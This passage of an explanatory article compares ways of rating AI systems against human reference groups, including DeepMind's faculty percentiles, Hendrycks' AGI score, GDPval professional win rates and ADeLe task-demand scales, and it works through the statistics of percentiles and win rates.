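On the journal cases, MAI-DxO was therefore at least Competent compared with the doctors in the study. Its true percentile was almost certainly much higher, since it's very unlikely that two-fifths of the doctors were brilliant and the rest never got a diagnosis right. To find out whether it was Expert or Virtuoso, researchers would need each doctor's score on a shared set of cases. For Virtuoso, they would also need hundreds of doctors.

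The choice of doctors matters too. 박 relayed a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the participants were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. Generalists are a sensible reference group for a tool meant to help generalists, but a hospital that wanted to replace its specialists' advice would need a comparison with specialists.

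Performance in research mathematics is even harder to express as a percentile. When a system solves an open problem, everyone who had tried it before is tied at zero. If a mathematician guided the work, the solution doesn't give the system and the mathematician separate scores. To rank a system among research mathematicians, testers would need a set of problems chosen in advance, a record of failures as well as successes, and mathematicians willing to spend comparable time on the same problems.

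Even a secure Superhuman rating in mathematics would do little to raise a system's general level. In the ten-task example, the system's best result could rise from the 99.9th percentile to better than every human who has ever lived, and its level would stay the same under every rule in the table. Developers would have to improve its performance on its weak tasks to raise that level.

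## What have critics and DeepMind proposed instead?

Two DeepMind papers from 2026 moved away from skilled adults as the yardstick. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes ranking systems against a broad sample of adults, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human as its standard for AGI. Outside DeepMind, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work, keeps experienced professionals as the comparison. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents ADeLe, a method that rates how demanding tasks are instead of ranking systems against people.

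| Proposal | Reference group | What it scores | Problem it fixes | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | adults with at least an upper secondary education | ten mental faculties | vague reference group | few specialists in the sample |
| Genewein and colleagues | median human for AGI, large groups of experts for superintelligence | most cognitive tasks | better tools raise the bar for superintelligence | no list of tasks |
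| Hendrycks and colleagues | one well-educated adult | ten abilities with equal weight | no agreed tasks or weights | no ranking against real people |
| GDPval | experienced professionals | finished pieces of work | no direct comparison with workers | win rates are not percentiles |
| ADeLe | none | the difficulty a system can handle | dependence on who takes the test | no ranking against people |

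### A broad sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, whose authors include Morris and Legg, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. DeepMind's researchers expect a system that is seriously weak in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks most people can do.

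Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

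The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of one level, so nobody has to decide how many tasks count as "most". Testers still have to combine the task results within each faculty. They could add them up or use a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

The researchers describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This understates how unusual such a profile would be in a person. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11.

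The researchers say that a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample. Matching the sample's best score would be a somewhat stronger test, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score also tends to rise with the number of participants. The best of 100 random people is, on average, at about the 99th percentile of the population, and the best of 1,000 is at about the 99.9th. A bigger study would therefore make the best score harder to match, but would only make the estimate of the 99th percentile more precise.

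The researchers required an upper secondary education because they wanted a wide range of people who had the knowledge and abilities that adults usually develop through formal education. Such a sample contains few specialists, even though the framework counts legal, medical and financial knowledge as part of memory. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, and every lawyer knows more law than everyone else, a system at the 99th percentile for legal knowledge could know less law than every lawyer in the sample.

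### Tests and baselines since March 2026

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* presents its framework with profiles of hypothetical systems only. It identifies large gaps in the available tests. According to its announcement, DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Turn Bench, a winner in a DeepMind hackathon, is a set of simple strategy games in which the goal or the rules can change midway. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon reported that some models stuck with plans that could no longer work. All five human testers found the games quite trivial. The results are useful evidence of a weakness in the models, but they can't support a high percentile, because a test that nearly everyone wins can't separate the median person from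 the best one in a hundred.

Other researchers have built tests for some of the same abilities. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests metacognition partly by asking a model which of a problem's conditions were relevant, so a model can solve the problem and still score poorly. *RAIL* (2026), a test for models that process sound, has a human baseline from 24 adults with normal hearing, who each answered 100 of the 640 questions. On average, fewer than four people answered each question. This gives a rough human average, but 24 people are far too few to locate the 99th percentile.

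*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks. No single group of people had done all 13, so the reference group had to vary by task.

Their results also cast doubt on giving each faculty a single score. Psychologists test working memory by asking people to repeat lists of digits and to reverse them. The models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three-digit lists correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. An average would hide this difference. The models could also see the digits throughout, so their success on long lists doesn't show a large memory. Across all the tasks, grouping by faculty predicted the scores of new model families no better than grouping at random. Hou and colleagues used five groups of tasks, not DeepMind's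 ten faculties, and did not test the leading closed models. But a percentile for "memory" will be hard to interpret if AI systems' memory skills don't rise and fall together as people's do.

### The median human and the moving baseline

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, describe AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this level with Competent AGI. Their definition omits the word "skilled" from the 2023 definition, which lowers the bar for any skill that most people lack.

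They also suggest that a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Morris and colleagues call a similar system Expert AGI and place it two levels below superintelligence. Both descriptions make sense, because a system can be no better than an expert at any one task and still perform at expert level on a wider range of tasks than any person can.

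Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than Level 5 does. A system must outperform large groups of experts, not just every individual, on virtually all tasks. One reason is that a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it awkward to compare with one person.

Any human baseline also rises as education, textbooks and better technology make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues give an extreme example, in which people match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task. If that counted as human performance, no system could ever outperform humans.

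Their remedy is to compare the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the tools and knowledge available in 2010. They judged that experts with these resources could not build an ASI first. To qualify as an ASI, a system must reliably outperform such groups and work much faster, perhaps ten times as fast. They also considered defining ASI as a system that does no better with human help than without it, but rejected this partly because it could set a much higher bar if AI assistance kept making people more capable.

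The 2010 limit makes the definition clearer but not testable, since nobody can assemble such a group. Testers could partly substitute problems that whole fields have failed to solve, although few problems have ever had tens of thousands of people working on them together. The limit applies only to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues tie AGI to today's humans, so its baseline can still move as people's education and tools improve. Testers could apply the same idea to ordinary percentiles by stating a year and a set of tools, such as "the 90th percentile of translators in 2023, using 2023 software".

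### One well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test results correlate in people. They chose ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and divided each into narrower parts. General knowledge, for instance, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

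| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

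These scores come from a specified collection of tasks. Assessors judge by hand whether a system can do each kind of task, and they can add the best tests available at the time. This keeps the method up to date, but two assessors could disagree about the same model.

GPT-5's 57% is its share of the available points, not its percentile among well-educated adults. Each ability is worth at most 10 points, so excellent mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

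This approach specifies the list of abilities and their weights, both of which Morris and colleagues left open. But *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites it among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance, and the criticism is fair. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would struggle with at least one of these, so scoring 100% may be harder than meeting the definition.

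### Do expert standards set the bar too high?

Hendrycks and colleagues left out specialised professional know-how because they wanted to avoid judging machines against a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know. In their view, a system, like a person, can have human-level intelligence without being able to do every job in the economy.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models already had general intelligence. They reasoned that no person is good at everything, so it makes no sense to require this of a machine.

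That is a good reason not to call a system less than human for lacking some professional skills, but a weaker reason to drop the higher standard altogether. A system could be as intelligent as a person and still be unable to do a surgeon's or a programmer's work.

A lower bar also needs a definition. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there" after the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. The review includes one direct comparison with people, from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments with no written instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it outperformed the typical person at this kind of puzzle,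 but it doesn't show whether Astra outperformed 90% or 99% of people, or how it compared with them at other things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

### Rating the tasks instead of the people

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, measures what a task requires, which avoids the need to choose a reference group. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and kinds of knowledge. On most knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to an undergraduate degree and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. The first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

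Researchers then give the questions to an AI system and record how its success rate falls as the demands rise. Its score on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right, if they are no more demanding in other ways. A system that scores 4 for chemistry can answer about half of undergraduate-level chemistry questions correctly. The score stays the same if people become better educated or get better software. Researchers can also compare a system's profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether it will succeed. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, presents this as a main purpose of the method.

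However, the scales stop at level 5+, and the 2025 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledged that they would need higher levels as AI improved. A level also does not by itself show how many people could reach it.

Romero and colleagues tried to link ADeLe's levels to human performance with a whole-world scale. They defined a question's difficulty as L = −log_B(p), where p is the estimated share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. If B is 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. ADeLe's original rule of thumb assumed a factor of 10 for every scale, but Romero and colleagues estimated a separate factor for each, because a step up in reasoning may exclude more people than a step up in knowledge. Since the levels again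 depend on human performance, this approach brings back the problem of estimating how everyone alive would do on a test that few of them have taken.

### Comparing AI with professionals

GDPval comes closest to the narrow reading of "skilled adults". Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks written by professionals from 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. For each task, experts from the same occupation compare a professional's work with an AI model's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

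A 50% win rate can be far from the 50th percentile. Suppose every professional's work always earns 7 out of 10, while an AI system earns 8 on half of the tasks and 0 on the rest. The system wins half of its comparisons, but its average mark is 4, which is lower than every professional's and puts it at the 0th percentile for average quality.

The choice of professionals can instead make a win rate understate a system's percentile. If everyone's work were perfectly consistent and the professionals all came from the top half of their occupation, a system that beat half of them would be at the 75th percentile of the whole occupation. The treatment of ties also matters, because a system that wins 40% of comparisons and ties 10% has a 50% "wins or ties" rate even though it loses more often than it wins.

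Win rates above 50% are also hard to convert into percentiles, because they depend on how consistent people's work is. Suppose professionals' skills follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of each person's work varies around their skill level with a standard deviation of s. If the AI system's work varies by the same amount and its skill is z standard deviations above the professionals' average, its chance of beating a random professional is Φ(z/√(1 + 2s²)), where Φ converts a z-score into a percentile. The table shows what a 71% win rate would mean, ignoring ties.

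| Variation between one worker's pieces of work | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| none (s = 0) | 71st | Competent |
| as large as the differences in skill (s = 1) | 83rd | Competent |
| three times as large (s = 3) | 99th | Virtuoso |

To calculate a percentile, researchers would need many pieces of work from each professional, so that they could rank the people as well as the pieces. GDPval's win rates are still useful to employers, who often care more about how a particular piece of work will turn out than about the system's rank in a profession.

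### The case for keeping skilled adults

Broad baselines work best for abilities that nearly everyone uses, but much paid work depends on abilities that most people never acquire. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for example, researchers rated jobs' tasks on 18 general capabilities, including memory and communication, and deliberately left out the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. A system's profile on these capabilities could show that it lacks the memory to follow a long legal case, but not that it knows enough law to argue one.

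DeepMind's researchers accept a version of this point. They write that tests of mental faculties cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. A system meant for law or medicine should then be compared with trained professionals.

The right reference group also depends on who is using the system. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a system that knows more law than 99% of adults may be well worth consulting, since the alternative is their own knowledge or a friend's. A client choosing between the system and a lawyer needs to know how it compares with lawyers.
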